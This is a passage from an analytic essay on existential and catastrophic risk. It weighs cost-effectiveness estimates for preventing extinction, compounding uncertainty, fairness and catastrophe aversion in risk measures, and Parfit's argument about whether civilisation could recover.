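Millett and Snyder-Beattie's budget pays for one century of protection, so the columns that assume risk falls only this century match it best. With a total risk of 20% per century, the amount at stake falls from 10^16 life-years to 10^12/0.2, or 5 × 10^12. This is 2,000 times less, so every cost per life-year rises by the same factor. Bostrom's result shrinks even more. With a billion lives per century and the same 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by 10^−8 saves 10^−8 × 10^9/0.2 = 50 expected lives instead of a hundred million.

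The third correction concerns population. Thorstad objects that Bostrom and others multiply the number of people a place could support by how long it will stay habitable, but populations may never grow that large. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, more than five orders of magnitude below 10^16.

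Thorstad also tests a far more optimistic model, by Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling other stars within a thousand years. Increasing the chance of surviving until then by *p* is worth

*p* × ∫ (*v*_e + *v*_s × *n*(*st*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *v*_e is the value of life on Earth, *v*_s the value of life around each settled star, *n*(*st*) the number of stars that settlers moving at speed *s* have reached by time *t*, and *r* the yearly risk of extinction. Tarsney assumed settlers would travel at 10% of the speed of light. Thorstad lowers this to 0.5%, so that each colony has a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers. With this change, the risk at which preventing extinction beats spending on global health falls from 1.34% to about 0.145% per century.

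If stars are evenly spread, the number reached grows with the cube of time, so the value of settling them is proportional to *s*^3/*r*^4. A tenfold error in the risk, *r*, therefore changes the estimated value by a factor of 10,000.

### A small chance of lasting safety

Replies to Thorstad focus on the assumption that the risk stays high. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state with almost no risk of extinction, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. If there is also a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, preventing a catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what it would be if later survival were certain. This reduction of two orders of magnitude hardly matters when the starting point is 10^52 lives. Bentham's Bulldog answers the point about population the same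 way, since a 1% chance that people fill the available space removes only two more orders of magnitude.

The reply is less decisive for smaller estimates. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie's survey-based costs rise a hundredfold, they become $12.50 to $500 per life-year, a range that includes the $100 benchmark.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad had already examined the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. He supposes that the risk is 20% per century during this time and much lower afterwards. The table gives his results for an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

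| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk stayed constant forever, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. Thorstad therefore agrees that the hypothesis could make preventing extinction enormously valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

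But Thorstad finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already have at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them would make each one's concern for humanity at most 20 times greater. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption, rather than new technology, as the source of risk. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

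Thorstad doesn't assess the argument that AI could end the danger because, he says, it raises too many questions for one paper. Bentham's Bulldog relies on this possibility, so the two don't engage with each other on the most important point. The possibility can affect the result even if it is unlikely. If we give a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, the action is worth at least 16 centuries, 160 times as much as with constant risk.

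Grilo raises a different objection, that preventing extinction in the next few decades might mostly make slightly better futures more likely, such as ones in which humanity dies out a little later, and hardly affect the chance of an astronomically good one. Moorhouse replies with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, whose only hope is a dangerous week at sea. Surviving that week would probably add decades of life. Grilo answers that he knows of no intervention with a measured effect on wellbeing that lasts more than a few centuries. The example works only if humanity will be safe once its present dangers pass, as the young person is after the voyage, so this dispute also depends on whether humanity is in a time of perils.

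### Other spending with permanent effects

Even if the future is enormous, preventing extinction may not be the only way to affect all of it. Parfit claimed that killing 100% of humanity would be far worse than killing 99%. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) examines an assumption behind this claim, that the population would recover from the smaller disaster.

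One method compares disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of current lives lost. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half the population but the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. Governments that care only about current lives should spend on each danger until an extra dollar would do equal good against any of them. A donor who also cares about future lives should then favour dangers with a high ratio.

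Of the three standard population models considered, only the Malthusian model leads to recovery. In that model, scarce natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more to live on and raise more children. If social norms determine family size instead, a population that falls by half stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1.

In the third model, named after the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a disaster raises wages. Higher wages let parents afford more children but also make time spent raising them more costly. With the values Alexandrie and Eden chose, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, but larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of the population.

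They also describe a charitable programme that saves a person's life with bed nets, for about $5,000, and gives that person an average share of the world's capital, for another $40,000. In the Becker-Barro model, adding people and capital in equal proportion makes the population permanently larger. If the future would otherwise contain 10^24 lives, spending $100 this way adds 2.75 × 10^11. Greaves and MacAskill had estimated 2 × 10^8 for $100 spent on biosecurity, about a thousandth as many.

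Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this result literally, because it assumes that the same population model holds indefinitely. They use it to show that other spending might compete with preventing extinction. Multiplying by 10^24 makes almost any small permanent effect look extraordinarily valuable, so which programme ranks highest depends on which effects last.

### Counting only people alive now

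Governments may not need estimates of the distant future to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Based largely on Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or 1.85% over the next decade.

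They estimate that a set of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over the decade would lower this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The measures include better vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least 5/9. The measures would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

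The weak point is the estimated reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as plausible but don't derive from data. On these cautious assumptions, the measures would fail the test if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are 20 times the costs, so the measures would still pass if their effect were ten times smaller, but not if it were a hundred times smaller.

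Whether the measures are worth funding also depends on the benchmark. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of five billion deaths saves five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of American transport policy but 16 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. A government could therefore reasonably fund the measures, while a charity that counts only present lives could reasonably choose bed nets.

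Shulman and Thornley think that calculations based on future generations could justify policies most voters would reject, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. For the same reason, they oppose counting future generations in estimates of cost per life-year that are then compared with the limits governments use for ordinary health spending.

### How errors compound

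Suppose an analyst's uncertainty about a number is lognormal, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. High and low errors are equally likely, but they don't cancel out. A value ten times the median exceeds it by nine times the median, whereas a value ten times smaller falls short by only 0.9 times. The mean is therefore higher than the median. If the standard deviation is *s* orders of magnitude, the ratio of the mean to the median is

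exp((*s* × ln 10)^2/2).

This is 14 when *s* is 1 and about 40,000 when *s* is 2. Multiplying just four independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, gives a product with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.

Most of a large mean comes from unlikely cases. When *s* is 1, the top 1% of possible values account for half of the mean. When *s* is 2, half comes from the top two in a million, all of them more than nine orders of magnitude above the median. We rarely have evidence of how likely such extreme values are, and some may be impossible, such as a probability above 100%. Grilo's estimate of the number of future lives has the same problem. He spreads his uncertainty evenly across the orders of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^54. The median is about 3 × 10^38, but the mean is 1.4 × 10^52, less than two orders of magnitude below the upper limit.

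Multiplying estimates that depend on one another causes further errors. Thorstad notes that N and L in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula should move in opposite directions, because a riskier future contains fewer lives. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, a dangerous one with a biological risk of 2% and 10^12 life-years at stake, and a safe one with a risk of 0.02% and 10^16 life-years at stake. Multiplying the average risk by the average stakes gives an expected loss of 5 × 10^13 life-years, but averaging the expected losses of the two worlds gives 10^12, 50 times less.

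### When a ranking survives

An error that changes the cost-effectiveness of every option by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that if a programme costing less than $250 billion had similar effects, preventing extinction and preventing small attacks would both be more cost-effective by the same factor. An error in the number of future lives changes only the value of preventing extinction, so it can reverse the ranking.

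When errors affect each option separately, the gap between the estimates has to be large compared with their uncertainty to guide spending. The table gives the chance that the option with the lower median is actually better, assuming the errors are independent and lognormal.

| Ratio of the medians | Standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude each | Standard deviation of 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 36% |
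| 100 | 8% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

By this standard, the choice between biosecurity and bed nets is far from settled. The costs of $250 and $100 per life-year differ by only 0.4 orders of magnitude, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of N alone span four. Their claim that preventing extinction is cheaper than preventing small attacks is more robust, but it depends on the source of the risk estimate. With a 20% background risk and a risk reduction that lasts one century, the survey still gives at most $10,000 per life-year, against at least $250,000 for small attacks. The figures based on laboratory research run from $62,500 to $3.1 million, so they overlap with those for small attacks.

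A ranking can also change when the analyst uses means instead of medians. Suppose a health charity reliably saves a life-year for $100, and another project has a median cost of $10,000 per life-year, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude. The charity has an 84% chance of saving more life-years per dollar. But the project's mean life-years per dollar is 40,000 times its median, and 400 times the charity's. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore fund the project. Some philosophers reject gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous gain, and would fund the charity.

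More research can sometimes narrow the uncertainty enough to settle the choice. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend further study of the risks before anyone spends large sums based on unreliable evidence. But research can also show that earlier estimates were too confident. Thorstad suggests that if analysts overlooked three considerations that each change the answer by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others.

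## Whether it matters who bears the loss

Disasters with the same death toll can differ in who dies. Suppose one disaster kills 1% of the people in every country, and another kills everyone in a single country of 80 million, slightly fewer people than live in Germany. Both have magnitude 7.90 and an order-of-magnitude loss of 0.004 for the world. The first would kill somewhat more people than the roughly 60 million who die in an ordinary year. It would be terrible, but every country would keep most of its families, schools and courts, whereas the second would end a nation.

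The contrast is sharper for small groups. If a disaster kills an entire people of 100,000, with its own language and customs, its magnitude is only 5. The world's population falls by 0.00125%, a loss of about 0.000005 orders of magnitude. The deaths of 100,000 people scattered around the world would get the same scores. Measured against the group's own population, the loss is infinite in orders of magnitude, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which groups deserve their own baseline.

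### A dollar lost by the poor

Totals in dollars have the same weakness. Economists often assume that a person's welfare, or utility, rises with the logarithm of their wealth. An extra dollar is then worth 1/*w* to someone with wealth *w*, so losing a dollar lowers the welfare of someone with $1,000 a hundred times as much as it lowers the welfare of someone with $100,000.

A flood could take $500 from each of a million people who have $1,000, and a market crash could take the same amount from each of a million people who have $100,000. Both would cost $500 million, or 10^8.7 dollars. But each flood victim would lose half their wealth, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, while each investor would lose 0.5%, or 0.0022 orders of magnitude. Under logarithmic utility, the flood would therefore do 138 times as much harm. This is more than the 100-fold difference in wealth because each dollar the flood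 victims lose makes the next one more valuable to them.

The size of this correction depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. If an extra dollar is worth 1/*w*^η to someone with wealth *w*, it is worth 100^η times as much to one person as to another who is 100 times richer. That ratio is 10 when η is 0.5, 100 when it is 1 and 10,000 when it is 2.

Converting deaths into dollars can give poor people's deaths less weight. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, and poor people can afford to pay less. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) cites a figure of about $8 million used by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Using one figure for everyone avoids valuing poor people's lives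 at less, but treats all deaths as interchangeable.

### Accidents as signals

Some risk analysts in the 1970s and 1980s proposed a formula in which an accident with *N* deaths harms society in proportion to *N*^α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as about 4,000 accidents that kill one person each. The common view was that α should be greater than 1.

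*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argued that there was too little justification for using any function of *N*, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, caused no immediate deaths but greatly increased public fear of nuclear power. Death-count magnitude is a function of *N*, so the objection applies to it too.

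If a signal matters because of the harms that follow, an analyst can add those harms to the total, whether they are later deaths or the cost of closing power plants. But people also object to risks for other reasons. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes research in which Slovic and his colleagues asked people about some 90 activities and technologies. Respondents overwhelmingly considered the risks of nuclear power involuntary, uncontrollable and unfairly distributed, and none of these complaints concerns the number of deaths.

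### Keeney's theorem

Many people want both to spread risk fairly and to avoid accidents that kill many people at once. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these goals can conflict. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) generalizes his theorem.

Suppose a policy moves some risk of death from one person to another whose risk is lower, without making the second person's risk higher than the first's. The expected number of deaths stays the same. If everyone's risks are independent both before and after the change, then by the theorem the possible death tolls become more spread out around their average.

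If one person has a 50% chance of dying and another has a 25% chance, and the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%. Giving each person a 37.5% chance raises it to 14.1%, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. If the original risks are *p* and *q*, and a policy moves an amount *d* from *p* to *q*, the chance that both die rises by *d*(*p* − *q* − *d*).

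| Each person's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25%, independent | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 37.5% each, independent | 39.1% | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| 37.5% each, never both | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 37.5% each, always both or neither | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Every row has 0.75 expected deaths, so a measure based on the expected total gives them all the same score. Someone who cares only about fairness between the two people would reject the first row, while someone who cares only about avoiding a double death would choose the third.

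The third row also shows why the theorem must assume independent risks. It is fairer than the first row, and the chance that both people die is lower. Bernard and colleagues point out that independence is often unrealistic for catastrophes, since a hurricane or a terrorist attack threatens many people at once. They give the example of a navigation system that makes good and bad drivers more equally safe, but has a software fault that could make all the cars crash on the same day. With three people, the theorem can fail even if no two people's risks are correlated. In one of their examples, making the risks more equal reduces the chance that all three die, from one in eight to zero.

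### One large accident or many small ones

Rheinberger and Treich define "catastrophe aversion" as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. They call the opposite preference "catastrophe acceptance". Both can seem reasonable, depending on the example.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

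The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who have to fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that they all live. Schelling thought they should fly together, since this almost eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

When researchers ask people to make such choices, they find more acceptance than aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices about lives, and classify 13 as acceptance, three as aversion and three as mixed. Among them are these:

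- Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether to reduce single-death accidents or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, although reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%.
- In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse.
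- In a Swedish survey on road safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death. Public administrators were divided, with about 40% on each side and 20% indifferent.
- Twenty-two senior French officials showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other considerations in mind.

The type of hazard also seems to matter. One study found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger found mild catastrophe acceptance for road accidents, with an estimated α of 0.84. At that value, a crash that kills ten people is about as bad as seven crashes that kill one person each.

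The wording of the question can reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

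Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether people would accept one certain death to spare a group from a shared gamble. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of *N* people with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each member. For a group of 100, the gamble has the same expected toll but a 26% chance of killing two or more people, and 100 of the 118 participants accepted the certain death. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble.

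Some apparent acceptance of catastrophe is probably a preference for fairness. Keller and Sarin also asked people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or 50 northerners a 5% risk and 50 southerners a 15% risk. Either way, ten people would die on average. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal risks, which Rheinberger and Treich count as catastrophe acceptance because the death toll is then more spread out. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths for equal risks and 2.96 for unequal ones. Participants' views about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so fairness is a much better explanation than a liking for large accidents.

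People may also mind a loss less when others share it. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, gave 91 people, mostly students, a 5% risk of losing €20, decided either by a separate draw for each person or by one draw for everyone. On average, they would pay €2.21 to remove the risk when the draws were separate, but only €1.92 when everyone shared one draw. The result needs repeating, partly because the reported statistical test has 99 degrees of freedom, which is impossible for a paired test on 91 people.

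These studies are weak evidence about the largest catastrophes. The choices about lives were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Psychophysical numbing, described earlier, might also make people underestimate how bad a large death toll is. Even a reliable survey would show only what people prefer, and those preferences could be wrong.

Some regulators have nevertheless built catastrophe aversion into their rules. They plot the number of deaths in an accident against how often accidents at least that deadly occur, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and draw a line above which the risk is intolerable. If the line has a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, or a hundred times rarer if the slope is −2. Regulators who use the steeper line and tolerate an accident with at least ten deaths once in 1,000 years would tolerate one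 with at least 100 deaths only once in 100,000 years. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits lack a good theoretical basis.

### Adding fairness before taking the logarithm

Welfare economists have a good reply to part of the complaint about totals, which is to give extra weight to losses by people who are worse off. An analyst can add up the weighted losses and then take the logarithm, which keeps the same scale but applies it to weighted losses instead of the raw total.

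One way to do this for incomes is to use the "equally distributed equivalent", the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. Suppose one person has $1,000 and another has $100,000. Their average income is $50,500, but under logarithmic utility the equivalent is $10,000. The next table shows what happens if one of them loses $900.

| Who loses $900 | Loss in total income, in orders of magnitude | Equivalent income afterwards | Loss in equivalent income, in orders of magnitude |
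|---|---|---|---|
| The poorer person | 0.004 | $3,162 | 0.5 |
| The richer person | 0.004 | $9,955 | 0.002 |

This method averages the individual losses. The poorer person loses one order of magnitude and the richer person loses none, so the average is 0.5. This corrects the comparison between the flood and the crash, but it can give one person too much influence, because if anyone's income falls to zero, the whole group's loss is infinite.

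Analysts can also adjust death tolls for age. An epidemic that kills a million children and one that kills a million 80-year-olds both have magnitude 6. If each child loses 70 years of life and each 80-year-old loses eight, the magnitudes in life-years lost are 7.85 and 6.90. An analyst who thinks people who die young have an even stronger claim than this difference reflects could give their lost years more weight.

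Fairness in risk is harder to include because people disagree about what it requires. Bovens (2015), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, argues that ranking policies by expected utility misses four kinds of concern about distribution, and proposes a model in which the analyst chooses the concerns that fit the case. Rheinberger and Treich compare several rules using three situations in which a coin toss affects two people:

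- Shared fate: both live or both die.
- Opposite fates: one lives and one dies, and the coin decides which.
- Fixed victim: the same person dies whichever way the coin lands.

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Add up everyone's expected welfare | All three are equal |
| Give priority to people with worse prospects | Shared and opposite fates are equal, and the fixed victim is worst |
| Give priority to people who end up worse off | All three are equal |
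| Use the equally distributed equivalent of the outcomes | Shared fate is best, and the other two are equal |
| Use a catastrophe-averse formula by Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber | Shared fate is worst, and the other two are equal |

None of these rules ranks opposite fates alone in first place, although it would be the natural choice for someone who wants both people to have an equal chance and at least one to survive. The equally distributed equivalent, which worked well for incomes, ranks shared fate higher because shared fate avoids inequality between a survivor and a victim. An analyst could design a rule that combines several concerns, but would still have to decide how much each one matters. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised the study of existential risk for leaving moral choices like these to a small and unrepresentative group.

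### The destruction of a group

Weights of this kind don't capture what is special about destroying a people. Suppose the 100,000 scattered victims have the same ages, incomes and prospects as the 100,000 members of the group. A rule that considers only the victims' welfare must give the two disasters the same score. A rule that also counts survivors' grief may even rate the scattered deaths as worse, because few relatives are left to mourn when a whole people dies. This is the same reason that Schelling's family should fly together.

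An analyst could count each of the group's 100,000 members as ten people, which would make destroying the group as bad as a million scattered deaths. But killing half the group would then score half as much as killing all of it, even though the 50,000 survivors could keep its language alive. If destroying a people of 1,000 is equally bad, each of its members would have to count as 1,000 people. That conflicts with the principle that every life has equal value.

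A better approach is to add a separate amount for the loss of the group itself. If that amount is equivalent to a million deaths, destroying the people of 100,000 scores 6.04 instead of 5. The score for the country of 80 million rises only from 7.90 to 7.91, because the scale is logarithmic and a million is small relative to 80 million. Raising that score by a full order of magnitude would require treating the loss of the nation as equivalent to 720 million deaths. The analyst must also decide which groups count, since people can belong to a nation, a religion and a linguistic minority at once.

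Even with this addition, the measure covers only the loss and leaves out the distinctive wrong of destroying a people on purpose. The United Nations' 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and sets no minimum number of deaths. An earthquake or a massacre could wipe out the same island people. Only the massacre would be a crime, but a measure based on outcomes would give both the same score, whatever weights the analyst chose.

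## How the chance of recovery changes the ranking of catastrophes

How much a catastrophe destroys also depends on whether the survivors can rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

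Killing the last 1% of people would also prevent all later generations. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit wrote that if this possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would fill a fraction of a second.

People can accept this conclusion for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in a larger sum of happiness, but would regret the lost achievements in science, art and the struggle for a just world. Parfit had especially high hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

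### How people judge the three outcomes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction.

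The researchers tested 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some participants saw altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
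|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people rank the catastrophes. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions, which were meant to weaken sympathy for the victims, both raised the share who agreed with Parfit, although the sterility effect was not statistically significant in the American sample.

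Beliefs about recovery may explain part of the pattern. The standard version did not specify whether the survivors would recover, while the version with a wonderful future guaranteed it. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations could reasonably give the majority's answer to the standard version if they doubt that civilisation could survive the loss of 80% of humanity.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China, but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Participants were also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Their median estimates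 of the actual risk were much lower, at 5% and 15%. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no significant effect on the probability participants required or on how they ranked extinction against problems such as health care.

### A simple model

One way to include recovery is to calculate

total loss = immediate deaths + chance of no recovery × future lives.

Suppose 10^13, or ten trillion, people will live in the future if civilisation recovers. Event A kills 4 billion people and has a 0.01% chance of preventing recovery. Event B kills 400 million and has a 1% chance. The expected loss from A is 4 billion plus 1 billion, or 5 billion lives. The expected loss from B is 400 million plus 100 billion, or 100.4 billion. B is therefore about 20 times worse, although it kills a tenth as many people. B's magnitude is lower than A's when measured by the death count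 (8.6 against 9.6), but higher when measured by total expected loss (11.0 against 9.7).

The ranking depends on how many future lives are at stake.

| Future lives | Total loss from A | Total loss from B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or they count for nothing | 4 billion | 400 million | A is 10 times worse |
| 30 billion | 4.003 billion | 700 million | A is 5.7 times worse |
| 364 billion | 4.04 billion | 4.04 billion | Equal |
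| 10^13 | 5 billion | 100.4 billion | B is 20 times worse |
| 10^16 | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | B is 100 times worse |

The second row uses the upper end of the low-fertility projection described earlier, and the last row uses Bostrom's estimate. With so many future lives, the immediate deaths hardly affect the ratio of the losses, which approaches the ratio of the two chances of no recovery.

Discounting can reverse the ranking too. Suppose the 10^13 lives are spread evenly over 100,000 years, so that 100 million begin each year. If an analyst discounts them by 5% a year, they count for only about 2 billion lives today, which makes A 9.5 times worse than B. Any discount rate above about 0.03% a year puts A first.

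Parfit rejected this kind of discounting. He wrote that a 5% rate makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is nearly 300 million, but his objection doesn't depend on the exact number. He accepted that we should give less weight to less likely predictions, but he thought analysts should do this by estimating the probabilities, because a distant death that does occur is as bad as a near one.

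A can also rank first if we estimate the probabilities. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from other causes every century, as in some of Thorstad's calculations, the expected number of future lives in this example falls from 10^13 to about 45 billion, which makes A nearly five times worse than B. So even people who value all lives equally can rank A and B differently if they disagree about how dangerous the future is.

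The model also shows that Parfit's comparison assumes the survivors are likely to recover. With 10^13 future lives and certain recovery, the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is about 1,260 times the difference between peace and killing 99%. The ratio falls to 92 if there is a 1% chance that the survivors never recover, and to nine if the chance is 10%. At about 50%, the two differences are equal. Rendall quotes an estimate that killing 100% would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%. In this model, that requires a chance of no recovery below one in a million and at least 8 × 10^15 future lives.

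This calculation treats any failure to recover as the loss of all future lives, although a smaller and poorer population might survive for a long time. It also leaves out the people who would never be born because of a slow recovery. If event A kept the population 4 billion lower for a century, and people lived for 80 years on average, about 5 billion fewer people would live. That would double A's total loss to 10 billion lives, which is still a tenth of B's.

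### Could civilisation recover?

Much of the early research on recovery concerned nuclear war. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Herman Kahn (1959) reported on a RAND Corporation study and argued that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe. In *On Thermonuclear War*, he matched different numbers of dead with the years the economy would need to recover, so that readers would stop treating all nuclear wars as equally hopeless. According to Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, Kahn believed that the public in the early 1950s found it hard to distinguish a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million, a difference of 1.7 orders of magnitude.

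One of Kahn's precedents was the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Germany occupied an area with 40% of the country's people and industry, and the country lost a third of its wealth, but it rebuilt in six years. This shows that a large state can recover from losses of that size. The case is weaker evidence about recovery from a war that kills 99% of humanity, because the Soviet government survived and most of the country's wealth remained.

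The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was less confident. Its study *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available on Atomic Archive, concluded that the speed of economic recovery, and even whether "a genuine recovery" was possible, seemed beyond calculation. The chapter on a large Soviet attack suggested that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances. But survivors would come disproportionately from rural areas, and recovery would also depend on whether they could organise themselves.

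A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, many more than a few million. If that estimate is right, the main danger would be that the survivors were too scattered, unskilled or disorganised to rebuild. The number of dead is then a poor guide to the chance of recovery, and a disaster like B could be harder to recover from than one like A, for example if it destroyed institutions that other countries rely on or left contamination that lasted for centuries.

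### Why smaller catastrophes may shape the distant future

Some people who care mainly about the distant future focus almost entirely on extinction, because they expect humanity to recover from anything less. Nick Beckstead argues against this in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), where he explains the strategy of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

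Beckstead thinks that, for most dangers other than advanced AI, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than extinction. He thinks civilisation would probably recover fully from such a disaster, but there is some chance it never would. If, for example, the smaller disaster is 100 times as likely as extinction and has a 1% chance of ruining the future, the two threaten the future equally. Beckstead gives no exact figures, but guesses that the two risks to the future are roughly similar.

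He has two general reasons for doubting that recovery is certain. The first is that nobody fully understands why science, wealth and political freedom have advanced so quickly in the last few centuries. The historian David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge, but the economic historian Joel Mokyr thought it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed this culture might end progress for a very long time.

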